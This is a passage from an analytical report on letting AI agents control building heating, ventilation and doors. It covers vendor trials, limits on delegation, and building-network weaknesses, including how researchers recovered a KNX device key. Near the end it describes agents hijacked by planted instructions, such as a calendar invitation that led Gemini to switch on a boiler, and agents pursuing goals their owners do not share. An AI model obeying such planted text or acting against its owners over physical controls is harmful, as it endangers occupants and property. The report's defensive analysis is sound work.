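The most striking result from a real building fits the case for exclusion less well. In an office with 30 workers, a language model set heating and cooling targets for two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, using sensor data, heat maps and the occupants' comments. The researchers reported energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.4% improvement in comfort. The review classes the trial as human-in-the-loop, with the occupants' feedback as a safeguard. That is a weaker check than approval, because people can complain about a cold room only after the model has made it cold. The trial covers one office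 and one research group, but anyone arguing for exclusion has to acknowledge that the model was setting temperatures when it produced the best field result.

The review's evidence also lags behind the technology. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, now old models, made up the largest group of models in the studies, and the review left out preprints, where newer work appears first. One reviewer did all the rating, and members of the review team had co-written one of the three studies rated near-term.

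Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on a simulated wheat field. Agents using the model managed irrigation and fertilizer for a 241-day season without human help, while a fixed software check vetted each action. They performed about as well as a controller trained specifically for the task, and outperformed it when the researchers changed the weather, location and soil. The result weakens the claim that language models can't manage a slow physical process. But the simulation had no tenants and no attacker sending emails to the agents, so it provides little evidence about the risks that most worry the security agencies.

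### The savings that exclusion gives up

Critics of excluding agents from the control path can point to Google's data centers. In 2016 the company built an AI system that recommended ways to cool them more efficiently, which operators then carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators said this took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the system control the cooling directly, with a new set of actions every five minutes. Energy savings were 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later.

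This shows that automatic control can save a lot of energy, but it is weak evidence for using language-model agents. Google used neural networks trained on data from its own cooling systems. The local control system checked every action against its own limits, and operators could return to ordinary rules at any time. A company can use a specialized controller like this and still keep office agents out of the control path. CISA and its partners advise checking whether an established technology would do the job before using AI, and Neubauer and colleagues still consider conventional methods the better default for control. In one simulation of a hospital's cooling plant, a system supported by a language model saved only 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy.

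Google's 30% saving is also measured against the period before AI control, so it doesn't show how much the company would have lost by using the AI only for advice. The loss probably depends on how often the settings need to change. A person can release a forgotten command or correct a holiday schedule in a minute or two, and the saving may last for months. But nobody can approve new settings for hundreds of rooms every five minutes. A company that wants such continuous adjustment has to automate it, which it can still do if agents are excluded, using other kinds of software.

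### Connections that the rule can miss

If the company refuses to connect an agent, staff may do it themselves. The BACnet connectors described earlier are free to download, and an engineer who is tired of typing setpoints could install one on a laptop that can reach the controllers. There is no good count of how often this happens. An unofficial connection could be worse than an official one, since nobody would watch its logs or know to remove it when the engineer leaves.

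Giving agents official read access should reduce the temptation to connect them unofficially, because many questions, such as why the fourth floor is hot, require only data. It won't satisfy somebody who wants the agent to enter commands. The company would also need to block commands from unknown computers through the building network rather than through an AI policy.

A company that has banned agents from its building controls could still acquire one when it replaces a controller. CISA and its partners note that some operational technology devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to make vendors disclose AI features in the contract and to keep the ability to turn those features off.

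Agents that can affect the controls indirectly are harder to keep out. The onboarding agent that gave Ines access to the server room had no connection to the door system. Pushing data out of the control network would not have stopped it, because the new job title reached the door system through an update that the company wanted. The company could stop the agent from editing job titles, or have a person decide who belongs to the group that opens the server room. The second option is probably less disruptive, since it affects only a few sensitive doors and lets the agent keep doing its job.

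### When people follow every recommendation

If building staff always follow an AI agent's recommendations, the agent is in effect in control, and this could easily happen. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it and miss safety information that the AI has missed. Neubauer and colleagues add that a model's explanation can be coherent and persuasive but wrong, and that this is hard to detect without expertise. Many offices have a facilities manager who is not a ventilation engineer. Such a manager might agree to close the outside-air dampers because the agent's reason sounds sensible, and is even less likely to check carefully when approving dozens of recommendations a day.

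Defenders of exclusion can reply that even an inattentive person limits the damage. A person can enter only so many changes in an hour and is usually asleep at night, while a hijacked agent with direct access could unlock forty doors in seconds at any hour. Most people would also question a request to unlock the whole building. This protection works much better against large, sudden or absurd actions than against a slightly wrong setpoint that looks like all the others.

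A company can make the person's check more independent. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to test AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. If an agent recommends more heat because a sensor reads 15°C, somebody can walk to the room and check whether it is cold or the sensor is broken. The recommendation should also carry the agent's name, or the technician who receives it may assume that a colleague has already thought about it.

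## The case for letting agents act within set limits

If a facilities manager approves almost every recommendation an agent makes, the approvals take time and may catch few mistakes. Some companies that build and buy agents for buildings propose instead that the agent make certain changes itself, within limits that people set beforehand, and ask about the rest. An owner might let the agent move meeting-room setpoints between 20°C and 24°C, but leave laboratories, server rooms and doors to people. Staff could read all the agent's changes in a log and override any of them.

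The argument starts from the state of ordinary buildings, which already waste energy and produce more alarms than their staff can investigate.

### Too many faults for too few engineers

Much of this case comes from companies selling the software, but the central claim has independent support. In *Innovating the next generation of commercial smart building software* (2024), Casillas, Granderson and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimate that equipment faults and control problems waste nearly 30% of the energy commercial buildings use. They put the potential savings at $17 billion. Software that detects faults already saves its users a median of 9% of their energy. The researchers think it could save much more, but a technician has to fix each fault, and buildings have too few of them.

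In *Agentic AI for building operations*, Noda, a Washington company that sells agents for commercial buildings, cites another Berkeley study, in which fault-detection software in 317 buildings reported an average of 245 faults per building each month. At that rate, a team looking after 20 buildings would face nearly 5,000 a month. Many of those faults share a cause, and Noda uses language models to group them, find the cause and estimate what a repair would save.

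The evidence of a labor shortage is weaker. Noda's *Agentic AI for Building Operations* (2026), a buyer's guide, warns that skilled engineers are retiring faster than employers replace them, but gives no figure. Noda's chief executive, Kate Henningsen, gives a figure of 15% in Commercial Observer's *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*, but she uses it first for the share of AI recommendations that staff carry out and then for the share of jobs that employers can fill.

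Agents with write access could relieve only part of the shortage, because they can't make physical repairs such as freeing a stuck damper. Casillas and colleagues distinguish mechanical faults, which need a technician, from wrong schedules and poor setpoints, which software can correct.

Building systems also work badly together. A large building can have tens of thousands of control points with inconsistent names and years of undocumented changes, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026). Noda's agents read lists of points and screenshots of the building management system (BMS) to work out which sensor belongs to which machine, and a person reviews the result. Language models are well suited to this tedious work.

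Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026) describes the next version of Niagara, software from the building-controls manufacturer Honeywell Technologies. It is due in early 2027 and is meant to connect heating, fire, security, door and lighting systems from any vendor. An agent on such a platform could learn from the door records that a floor is empty and cut its ventilation. It might also gain a way to reach the door controls, which an agent confined to the heating system would not have. Limits on the agent therefore matter more as the systems become better integrated.

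### Honeywell's trial at Nvidia's headquarters

Honeywell launched Forge Cognition on October 14, 2026, with technology from Nvidia and Dell. The product adds AI agents and digital replicas of equipment to a building's existing heating, cooling, security and power systems. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*. At its simplest, it is a chatbot that answers operators' questions about the building. In its launch announcement, Honeywell also promises agents that coordinate actions across systems autonomously.

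Honeywell has not switched on the autonomous mode, so for now the agents advise operators, who make the decisions. Suresh Venkatarayalu, its chief technology officer, told Lichtenberg that people would stay in the loop for "probably next two to three years", after which customers would decide when to switch. He also said he wouldn't deploy the agents without Honeywell's control system, so conventional controls remain underneath them.

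A buyer could easily miss the delay. *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), a trade report on the launch in Climate Control News, says that customers can use all three modes, and that operators set the level of oversight and can override it at any time.

The main trial began with a conversation in January at CES, a technology trade show. Nvidia's leaders asked which customer would prove the idea worked, and Honeywell proposed Nvidia. The two companies gave themselves 90 days to show results at Voyager, an Nvidia headquarters building of about 750,000 square feet. They agreed on five performance targets, measured the building's starting performance and tracked progress weekly across about 900 pieces of equipment. By late April, Honeywell had enough to give investors a three-minute live demonstration.

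The results come from Honeywell, mostly from Venkatarayalu, and the company's figures don't all match. Ankit Singh, who directs data and AI architecture there, said Honeywell had connected 100,000 assets for Nvidia, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy* (2026). Singh may have been counting individual sensors, or assets in other Nvidia buildings.

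Alarms were the first target. Venkatarayalu said that 90% to 95% of the alarms in Voyager's security and access-control system were false, and that Nvidia had eight or nine people per shift clearing them. Honeywell trained Nemotron, Nvidia's open-source model, on its own engineering knowledge to separate real alarms from false ones. Operators can open each classified alarm and mark whether they agree. Honeywell reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary BMS-related alerts.

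The first percentage is the share of security alarms that were false, and the second is the cut in unnecessary BMS alerts, so they don't show that Nvidia's security staff now have a tenth of the work. They also don't show how many real alarms the agents dismissed. Suppose a building produces 1,000 alarms a week, of which 930 are false. Removing 90% of the false ones leaves staff with 93 false alarms and 70 real ones to check. If the agents also dismissed 5% of the real alarms, that would be three or four a week, and one might be a forced door. People who clear hundreds of false alarms a shift miss real ones too, perhaps more of them, so a fair comparison needs the error rates of both the agents and the staff.

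The agents divided the utility bill for Nvidia's Voyager building by floor, zone and time of day, and found heating that ran to a standard of about 58°F (14°C) all year, with no adjustment for warmer weather. Venkatarayalu said they had identified savings of close to 10%, but the companies had not yet achieved them when the product launched. An engineer could probably make a lasting saving by correcting a heating rule like that once, by hand.

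The trial supports the claim that agents can sort alarms and find waste, but it didn't test agents acting on their own, which is the point in dispute. Honeywell is also running pilots at a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University and two of its own campuses.

Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, has made a broader argument for the product. In *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that facilities such as hospitals and data centers already run themselves "maybe 95%" of the time, and that the people who handle the exceptions can no longer keep up. This is a reason to give agents more of the work. But the launch plan has those same people checking the agents, and they may not have time unless the agents first handle enough of their false alarms.

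### What other products change by themselves

Noda's marketing gives different impressions of how much its software does on its own. On one sales page, Noda promises that the software "autonomously writes setpoints in real time" without an operator at the controls. In its September 2026 guide, Noda tells buyers that two-way control is off by default and that a person reviews the output before anything happens in a building. The home page, which is the most specific, says the software acts automatically only when a utility's signal or a condition on site calls for a change in electricity use, and only on equipment that somebody has configured and tested for that purpose. A person has to accept every other project.

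Noda's software mostly makes recommendations, but it can send commands when a utility wants a building to use less power. This is a sensible place to start letting software act, because the utility may want the reduction sooner than anyone could approve the changes. It is unclear from Noda's description whether a language model or a fixed rule sends those commands. The company uses both kinds of software, and in its guide it rules out giving any model open access to the control system.

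R-Zero, another American company, has one product that recommends changes and another that makes them. R-Zero's *Continuous Building Savings* describes a device that reads the BMS over BACnet and sends data to the company's cloud, where software ranks possible savings. The customer approves any setpoint change. At 685 Third Avenue, a New York office tower of about 650,000 square feet, R-Zero identified $77,000 in possible savings within 30 days, according to Climate Control News. The report doesn't give the amount actually saved, and the 10% at Voyager was also only a possible saving.

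R-Zero's other product changes ventilation without human approval. The *BACnet Gateway Explainer* describes how sensors detect people and an on-site device marks each zone as occupied or empty, then publishes that signal on the building's network. The building management system (BMS) reads the signal and adjusts airflow and temperature under its existing rules. R-Zero never has to send a setpoint command, but a wrong "empty" signal could still cut the air to a full room. This is indirect reach, although fixed logic produces the signal and a language model need not be involved.

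| Product | What it changes without approval | What a person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forge Cognition | Nothing while the autonomous mode is off | What to do about the agents' findings |
| Noda | Electricity demand, on equipment tested for it | Every other fix |
| R-Zero, savings reports | Nothing | Setpoint changes and repairs |
| R-Zero, occupancy ventilation | Airflow and temperature, through the BMS | The zones and the rules the BMS follows |

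Buyers learn very little from the words "agentic" and "autonomous", so it is more useful to ask which objects the software can write to today. Noda's guide sensibly suggests also asking whether the owner can change that access later, and by what process.

### Results from software that does send commands

Better evidence on automatic control comes from conventional software and machine learning. In 2022 the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, published a trial of a cloud service that started air-handling units and slowed their fans according to weather and occupancy. The report, *EMIS with Automated System Optimization*, found that after some trial and error the service controlled the units consistently at three of four sites, and that the fan adjustments ran for more than a year without operational issues. At the fourth site the adjustments ran only intermittently.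 Staff liked the service, and one said it was "impossible to track 30,000 points in a building".

The financial case was less impressive. The pandemic had emptied the buildings, so researchers modeled the energy savings instead of measuring them, and estimated 5% to 11% of whole-building use at two sites. Automatic control raised the subscription from 2 cents to 10 cents per square foot a year. In Dallas, the owner would have paid $25,311 a year to save $7,343. In Austin, the subscription cost slightly more than it saved, though GSA calculated that the project would pay for itself in under five years at the average electricity and gas prices across its buildings.

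Casillas and colleagues report two smaller tests. At an office building in Toronto, software that adjusted the air pressure in the ducts to match demand saved 15% to 30% of fan energy, depending on the season. At a Washington courthouse, software corrected the setpoints of six zones. The building's staff then had the old values restored, so nobody could measure a saving.

MIT has had larger energy savings on its own campus, where machine learning that accounts for weather, occupancy and grid conditions cut one building's summer energy use by 10% to 70%. But simply allowing a wider range of temperatures saved 5% to 30% there, and MIT had already spent eight years upgrading its controls. It now plans to use class schedules to control heating and cooling in about 160 classrooms.

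*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) is a reason to treat all such percentages with some caution. One plausible cause is that a test room that uses less heating draws warmth through the walls from neighboring rooms, which then need more heating. R-Zero's claim of roughly 30% savings in a hospital comes from monitored zones in administrative areas, so it may not hold for the whole hospital.

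These trials show that software can change fan speeds and setpoints for long periods without trouble, and that the savings may not cover the cost. None tested a language model that chooses its own steps, and Neubauer and colleagues found few such systems in real buildings in their review.

### Whether the limits would hold

Critics can accept all of this and still object that commercial pressure will loosen the limits an owner sets at launch. In *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Venkatarayalu said some customers whose present controls cut their energy use by 7% are asking for a further 30% or 40% from AI. Honeywell markets its Forge software as a route to "semi-autonomous and, ultimately, autonomous systems". In *AI Energy Efficiency*, R-Zero promises "verified performance, not recommendations" and tells customers it gets paid only when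 it delivers. A vendor paid that way loses money whenever a cautious operator refuses a change. The service GSA tested cost five times as much with automatic control as without it, so its seller also has an incentive to favour automatic control.

Limits could loosen through changes that each look reasonable. An owner might let an agent adjust the temperature in meeting rooms by two degrees, then by four during a heatwave, and then add the lobby. A year later, somebody adds the server room because it has the largest cooling bill, without ever deciding whether an agent should control the cooling of equipment that overheats in minutes.

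The people who loosen the limits may also not have to deal with the consequences. At the Washington courthouse, the managers responsible for standards across many buildings welcomed outside control, while the operators who had to keep that building working were apprehensive. Under Honeywell's plan, the customer makes the switch to autonomy, and "the customer" could mean either group.

The clearest precedent is Google's move from AI that advised its data-center operators to AI that controlled the cooling directly. Supporters can point out that the advice came first and that Google kept independent checks on every action, though a critic would call the move the predicted slide from advice to control. Kapur has said that Honeywell will probably build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous".

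Supporters also reply, more generally, that people normally come to trust automation by handing over a little control at a time and keeping records. An agent might spend its first months only making recommendations, while operators mark each one right or wrong. It could then change setpoints in empty rooms at night, and later in occupied offices. The field trials followed parts of this pattern. The courthouse operators asked whether the BMS would log the software's changes and what priority its commands would have, and Casillas and colleagues chose zones that were empty at the time. GSA advises getting operators' consent early and testing automatic control at night and on weekends.

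If an agent's log shows 300 decisions in a row without an error, that is good evidence that its error rate is below about 1%, assuming the decisions are independent. An agent with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making n decisions in a row without an error, and that chance falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. An error rate below about 1% may be low enough to let the agent control the temperature of a meeting room.

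Venkatarayalu said that Honeywell's customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, and that the most advanced models "could be at 85%". He was speaking at a conference and cited no test to support these figures. Demonstrating 99.9999% accuracy, or one error in a million, would take about three million decisions without an error. At 100 decisions a day, that would take 82 years in a single building. A vendor could do it in a month by pooling the logs of a thousand buildings, provided the buildings were similar enough for a good record in one to count as evidence for another.

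The calculation also holds only if future decisions resemble past ones. An attacker who hides an instruction in a tenant's email is deliberately creating a case the log doesn't contain, so a year of good setpoints is little evidence of how the agent would respond. Doors need their own record for the same reason, and it needs to be much longer because unlocking a door wrongly even once can do lasting harm.

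Gradual delegation answers the objection well only if the owner can reduce an agent's permissions as well as expand them. The owner could require a named person to approve each wider limit, with the operators' agreement, and could return the agent to only giving advice after a serious mistake, and probably should also do so when the vendor replaces the underlying model. Noda advertises that it uses whichever leading model best suits a task, so an agent may later run on a different model from the one it used when the owner granted a permission.

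## The case for securing the building network first

An owner can forbid an agent to change the heating, or limit it to moving a setpoint by two degrees, but either rule works only if the owner controls who can send commands to the building. Many owners don't have that control. A gateway left open to the internet accepts commands from anyone, the controllers behind it don't check who sent them, and a contractor who finished the job years ago may still have a working login.

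Several people who investigate building break-ins regard weaknesses like these as the main danger. Peter Panholzer and Felix Eberstaller of Limes Security, an Austrian firm specializing in industrial systems, blame installations connected to the internet without protection. Stephen Cobb, an independent risk researcher, warned in Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) that criminals could turn attacks on unsecured buildings into a business like ransomware. *Hackers Don’t Need Your Passwords. They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026), an article on the trade site AutomatedBuildings.com, makes a similar case to facility managers.

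They all address human attackers and none mentions AI agents, so applying their argument to agents is an inference from the incidents. An agent that makes a mistake or obeys a planted instruction still needs a way to reach the equipment. It is most likely to find the ones intruders already use, such as a controller that accepts any command, a password in a settings file, or an account with far more permissions than it needs. If the owner fixes these weaknesses, an agent that goes wrong can do much less, and the work is useful even if the owner never installs an agent.

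### An office building locked with its own password

KNX, one of the standards that Home Assistant supports, has no central computer. Each switch, motion detector and valve controller stores its own program, including a table of the signals it should send or respond to. An installer loads these programs from a laptop and can set a password, called the BCU key, on each device to stop anyone else from changing its program.

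In October 2021, a technician from a German engineering firm phoned Limes to say that he could no longer operate an office building where the firm had installed hundreds of KNX devices. Somebody had erased about three-quarters of the devices and then set the BCU key. For several weeks, people had to switch the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. Eberstaller's IT-SECX conference slides, *House of Br1cks*, add that the heating, ventilation and shutters had also stopped working. A dentist in the building couldn't treat patients because the compressed air for the drills had failed.

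Limes thinks the attackers connected over the internet to a KNX gateway, which links the building's control cable to an ordinary computer network, then listed the devices on the cable, erased their programs and set the key. This is a reconstruction, because the system kept no logs. The attackers left no ransom note, so their motive is unknown.

The firm still had copies of the programs, but a locked device cannot be reprogrammed or reset. The manufacturers it contacted considered the devices beyond repair and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

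A BCU key is four bytes long, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible keys. Limes could try only about ten a second over the slow control cable, and trying them all at that speed would take more than 13 years. Panholzer estimated four years in Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022), but that was still far too long for people waiting to use their offices.

The firm sent Limes four locked devices from different manufacturers, and Eberstaller's team tried to read the key from the chips inside. Two types of chip had memory protection switched on, which blocked the attempt. The last chip they tried had no protection, so they could copy its memory to a computer.

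The team still didn't know where in the memory to look for the key. But a locked device lets a programmer change its address, the number that identifies it on the cable. The team changed the address, copied the memory again and compared the two copies. The bytes that had changed showed where the device stored its address, and the key seemed likely to be nearby.

Nothing in that part of the memory looked like a key, so the team listed every run of four consecutive bytes in it, starting with bytes 1 to 4, then bytes 2 to 5, and so on. A stretch of 5,000 bytes produces only 4,997 candidates. A program tried each candidate on a device and found the key within 45 minutes. The key worked on all four devices. The engineering firm typed it into its own software and had the building running again half an hour later.

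The recovery depended on luck, because one manufacturer had left a chip unprotected and the attackers had used the same key throughout the building. Panholzer said that a different key for each device would have made recovery much harder.

In *Objekt mit 12 Linien & >300 Geräten angegriffen; 70% der Geräte kaputtprogrammiert*, ziceva (2022), a hobbyist in Romania, described helping the owner of another locked system, where every chip had its protection on. The hobbyist found a faster connection inside the wall buttons and wired 69 devices to 23 cheap circuit boards, which tried different keys in parallel. The boards found the right key after about 15 days, having tried 37% of the possible keys. This method also works only if the devices share a key.

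Other owners had to buy new equipment. In KNX Association's *Security*, the installer Andy Ellis recalls a site that had lost its lighting and heating. The faulty parts had a BCU key that nobody remembered setting, and most of them couldn't be reset. Replacing them would cost many thousands of pounds. Ellis never learned the cause, but thought a remote attack very likely because the site was connected to the outside world.

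### The warning of July 2026

Limes named the campaign KNXlock. In February 2022, Schneider Electric's *Spacelogic KNX* (2022) warned customers of confirmed attacks through badly exposed gateways. By November, researchers knew of at least 20 affected buildings, though Panholzer said the attacks had slowed.

A US government advisory, CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023), followed the next year. It covers devices that have no BCU key yet, since an attacker can set the first one, and it mentions reports of attackers exploiting the flaw. On July 15, 2026, CISA (2026) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation". Federal agencies had until July 29 to respond, according to OpenCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-4346*.

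CISA's listing is good evidence that attackers have used the method, but it doesn't show that a new wave of attacks has begun. The notice gives no date, place or number of attacks, and the agency already had reports of exploitation three years earlier. For the same reasons, the notice doesn't support the claim in Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) that the listing confirms the attacks never stopped.

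Inside Lighting also reports that more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems are reachable from the internet, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It attributes the figure to Limes, which relies on scans by another company, Alpha Strike Labs. "Potentially vulnerable" doesn't mean that anyone has attacked these systems.

An older scan found a similar number. Keuper (2019), in *Vulnerability in KNX Standard for Residential and Commercial Building Automation*, counted 17,444 buildings with KNX systems connected directly to the internet. Germany had the most, but Spain had only eight fewer, which doesn't fit the pattern in the newer figures. The two scans probably used different methods, so the small drop is not evidence of progress. Several years of warnings do not seem to have made exposed systems rare.

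BACnet equipment is exposed too. DIVD, a Dutch group that warns the owners of insecure systems, found 12,572 vulnerable BACnet systems in its own scan. Its report, *Case*, also cites a count by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, of 29,736 systems with BACnet's usual port open. A company should therefore be wary of quoting any single count as the number of buildings at risk.

Software updates can't fix the KNX flaw, because it is part of the standard. Owners can take the gateway off the public internet, require a virtual private network (VPN) for remote access, and set the BCU key themselves before an attacker does. The KNX Association recommends giving the key to the building's owner with the project documents, so that it isn't lost when the installer leaves. The association's *What makes KNX the secure solution for your smart building* announces an online tool that checks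 whether an installation is reachable from the internet.

The BCU key protects a device's programming but doesn't block everyday commands, so someone who can reach an open gateway could still switch off the heating in a building where every device has a key. DIVD (2022) confirmed that anyone who connects to such a gateway can control the equipment behind it. An agent with KNX tools sends the same kind of everyday command, so setting the key would protect the building from a lockout but wouldn't stop the agent from turning off the heating.

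### What assessors keep finding

Outsiders can count exposed gateways, but they can't count the other weaknesses inside building systems. Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025) describes what the company finds when it assesses these systems for their owners. Many devices still have their default usernames and passwords. Maintenance firms have remote access without a strong password policy, and administrators often log in without a second check such as a code from a phone. Kroll also reports missing backups, equipment the manufacturer no longer supports, and known flaws left unfixed for years.

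Help Net Security's *Your smart building isn’t so smart without security* cites a finding by the security company Claroty that 75% of organizations have building management devices with flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This figure counts organizations, not devices, so a single old controller could put a company in the 75%. *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation*, by Marek, Oberli and colleagues, describes a Swiss test environment where hackathon participants found ways to make devices run an attacker's commands. They also found secrets written into the devices' software by the manufacturer, which changing the login password doesn't remove.

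The 2026 AutomatedBuildings article cites a similar list from Dragos, another security company: old equipment, systems that depend on one another, remote access designed for convenience, reliance on outside contractors, and bad habits. Kroll, Claroty and Dragos all sell help with these problems, and Kroll gives no figures for how often it finds each one. But their lists agree with each other and with the tests of BACnet controllers described earlier, so it seems safe to treat the weaknesses as common.

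The lack of records may matter most for agents. Kroll found that most building systems have no central log, and Help Net Security notes that a broken air conditioner or a door that stops responding usually goes to the maintenance team as an ordinary fault. If an agent writes a bad setpoint in such a building, a technician may replace a working thermostat without anybody suspecting the agent. The missing records also weaken comparisons between agents and intruders. Few recorded building incidents involve agents, but agents are new and most buildings wouldn't have recorded such an incident.

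### A contractor's login and a camera company's server

The best-known case involving a building contractor is the theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and outside analyses, traces the theft to Fazio Mechanical Services, a small heating and refrigeration firm in Pennsylvania. Attackers emailed malware to Fazio and stole its login to Target's network at least two months before the breach.

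Fazio's login was for billing, contracts and project management, although people often describe the Target breach as a break-in through the heating controls. In *Statement on Target data breach*, Fazio denied remotely monitoring or controlling any of Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. The AutomatedBuildings article is wrong to say that the firm had remote access for monitoring.

It is unclear how the attackers got from there to the checkout terminals, but Target had probably not fully isolated its suppliers' portal from the rest of the network. The attackers installed software that copied card data from the terminals' memory. Target's security team didn't act on urgent alerts from its security systems. Executives testified that they first learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on December 12, about a month after the attackers got in. The attack didn't affect the stores'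 heating or doors, and the clean-up included replacing stolen cards before thieves could use them.

The case supports the warnings about contractors' access, though it is not evidence that attackers can easily reach heating controls. Office agents could create a similar risk. A company might give an agent that processes contractors' invoices the same kind of login that Fazio had, and assume that the login gives access only to invoices.

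The 2021 breach at Verkada, the company whose door software appeared in the onboarding example, began in the supplier's own systems. Intruders found administrator credentials on a misconfigured customer support server that was open to the internet, and used them to log in to the tool Verkada's staff used to help customers. They accessed the cameras of 97 customers, according to Verkada's *Summary* (2021). They may also have obtained door-system data, including badge credentials, for eight customers. Verkada found no sign that anyone had tampered with its door controllers.

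According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), the intruder had access to more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and prison cells. Verkada's worst-case figure for cameras reached through the support tool is 4,530. The two numbers are compatible because the government counted the cameras that the login could open, while Verkada counted those that the intruder might have opened. The government's kind of count is more useful for assessing the risk from an agent, since it can be made before anything goes wrong.

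Verkada learned about the intruders only when a news outlet called for comment, and it cut them off within two hours. Consultants had warned it a month earlier about administrator privileges and its inventory of equipment. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, later announced a settlement that required a security program with outside audits. The settlement's $2.95 million penalty was for marketing emails, not for the breach.

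A Verkada customer with a perfectly secure office network could still have lost its badge data, because the weakness was in the supplier's cloud service. Securing the building network therefore has to include securing the supplier accounts that can access it.

Well-documented attacks with physical effects are less common than the warnings suggest. In 2024 a cyberattack on Omni Hotels disrupted room key cards, reservations and payments. In 2021 attackers claimed to have reached the ventilation system at Boston Children's Hospital through its contractor, and tried unsuccessfully to extort money from the contractor. The AutomatedBuildings article mentions attackers locking and unlocking doors in occupied buildings, without naming a building or giving a date. KNXlock is the strongest of these cases because Limes examined the damaged devices itself.

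### Commands from people with permission

On October 4, 2021, a maintenance mistake, not a break-in, took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp down for about seven hours. During routine work, someone issued a command to measure the capacity of the network that connects Facebook's data centers, and it disconnected all of them. Facebook had software that checked such commands for mistakes, but a bug let this one through, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work effectively disconnecting Facebook data centers*.

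The outage reportedly also affected the doors. Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a message from New York Times reporter Sheera Frenkel, whose sources at Facebook said they were having trouble getting into buildings because their badges no longer worked. But SFist's *Facebook Employee ID Badges Weren't Even Working So They Couldn't Get In* (2021) found posts by people who claimed to work there and said their badges were fine. An expert in Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* guessed that the badge system looked up permissions on Facebook's servers, which were unreachable. Door controllers that store their own copy of the permissions would normally have kept working.

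Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the failure had also hit the internal tools its engineers needed for the repair. In a passage quoted in How-To Geek's *Why Was Facebook Down*, the company explained that the engineers had to go to the data centers in person, where strict physical security slowed them down. Whatever the truth about the badges, building owners should make sure that the people who repair the network can get through the door when the network is down.

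Facebook's outage also illustrates the main objection to securing the network first. The command came from inside the company during authorized work, so better passwords and a closed internet port would not have helped. They also would not help against an agent the owner has connected on purpose. A company could fix everything on Kroll's list, and the onboarding agent's change to Ines's job title would still open the server room.

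Defenders of the network-first view can reply that patches and passwords keep out people without permission, but two other measures on the list also apply to users who have it. These are an inventory, which both Kroll and the AutomatedBuildings article put first, and least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires.

| Measure | Effect on an intruder | Effect on an agent the owner has connected |
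| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a KNX gateway off the internet | Removes a way in | None, if the agent works from inside |
| Changing a default password | Stops an easy guess | None, once the agent has the new password |
| Inventory of devices, accounts and connections | Finds a forgotten gateway or login | Finds what the agent can reach |
| Least privilege | Limits what a stolen login can do | Limits what a mistaken agent can do |
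| Backups of device programs and settings | Speed up recovery | Speed up recovery |

The Justice Department gave some support to the claim about least privilege, listing it among several inexpensive measures, any of which, it said, "would have either prevented or minimized the impact" of the Verkada breach. The case was settled, so no court tested that allegation, but it is plausible. A support account that could open only the cameras of customers who had asked for help would have been much less useful to the intruder.

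The inventory will only help with agents if it covers their accounts and the business records that doors and ventilation depend on, as well as equipment. One of Limes' later clients believed its attackers had come in through a KNX gateway that somebody had installed during construction and forgotten to remove. A list of devices would have shown that gateway but not the onboarding agent.

The AutomatedBuildings article suggests asking when a contractor last used its access, whether that access expires, and whether each contractor has its own login or several share one. These questions work equally well for agents. An agent that uses the facilities manager's login, for example, would fail the last one because it shares a login.

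It makes sense to start with quick repairs to the building network, such as closing an exposed gateway or deleting an old contractor's account, and to restrict the agent's account in the same week. Setting rules for agents can't be left until every repair is finished, because replacing every controller that accepts unauthenticated commands would take years, and a company can connect an agent in an afternoon.

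Least privilege also doesn't help when an agent needs the risky permission to do its job. A company can confine a facilities agent to the fourth floor and give it a login that expires every night, but an agent that adjusts the temperature there has to be able to write setpoints. Whether it writes 21°C or 35°C then depends on the agent and on any limits in the controller.

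## Whether agents would misuse the controls they are given

An agent with permission to write setpoints could write a harmful one if an outsider hijacked it with a planted instruction, if it pursued a goal its owner doesn't share, or if it misread a label and changed the wrong machine. The evidence is most direct for hijacking, since researchers have taken over a real assistant and made it operate real equipment in a home. Most of the evidence on conflicting goals comes from simulations. Mistakes are probably the most common of the three, but there is little evidence about them from real equipment.

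### A calendar invitation that turned on a boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) made Google's Gemini assistant turn on a boiler, open windows and switch on lights by sending its user a calendar invitation.

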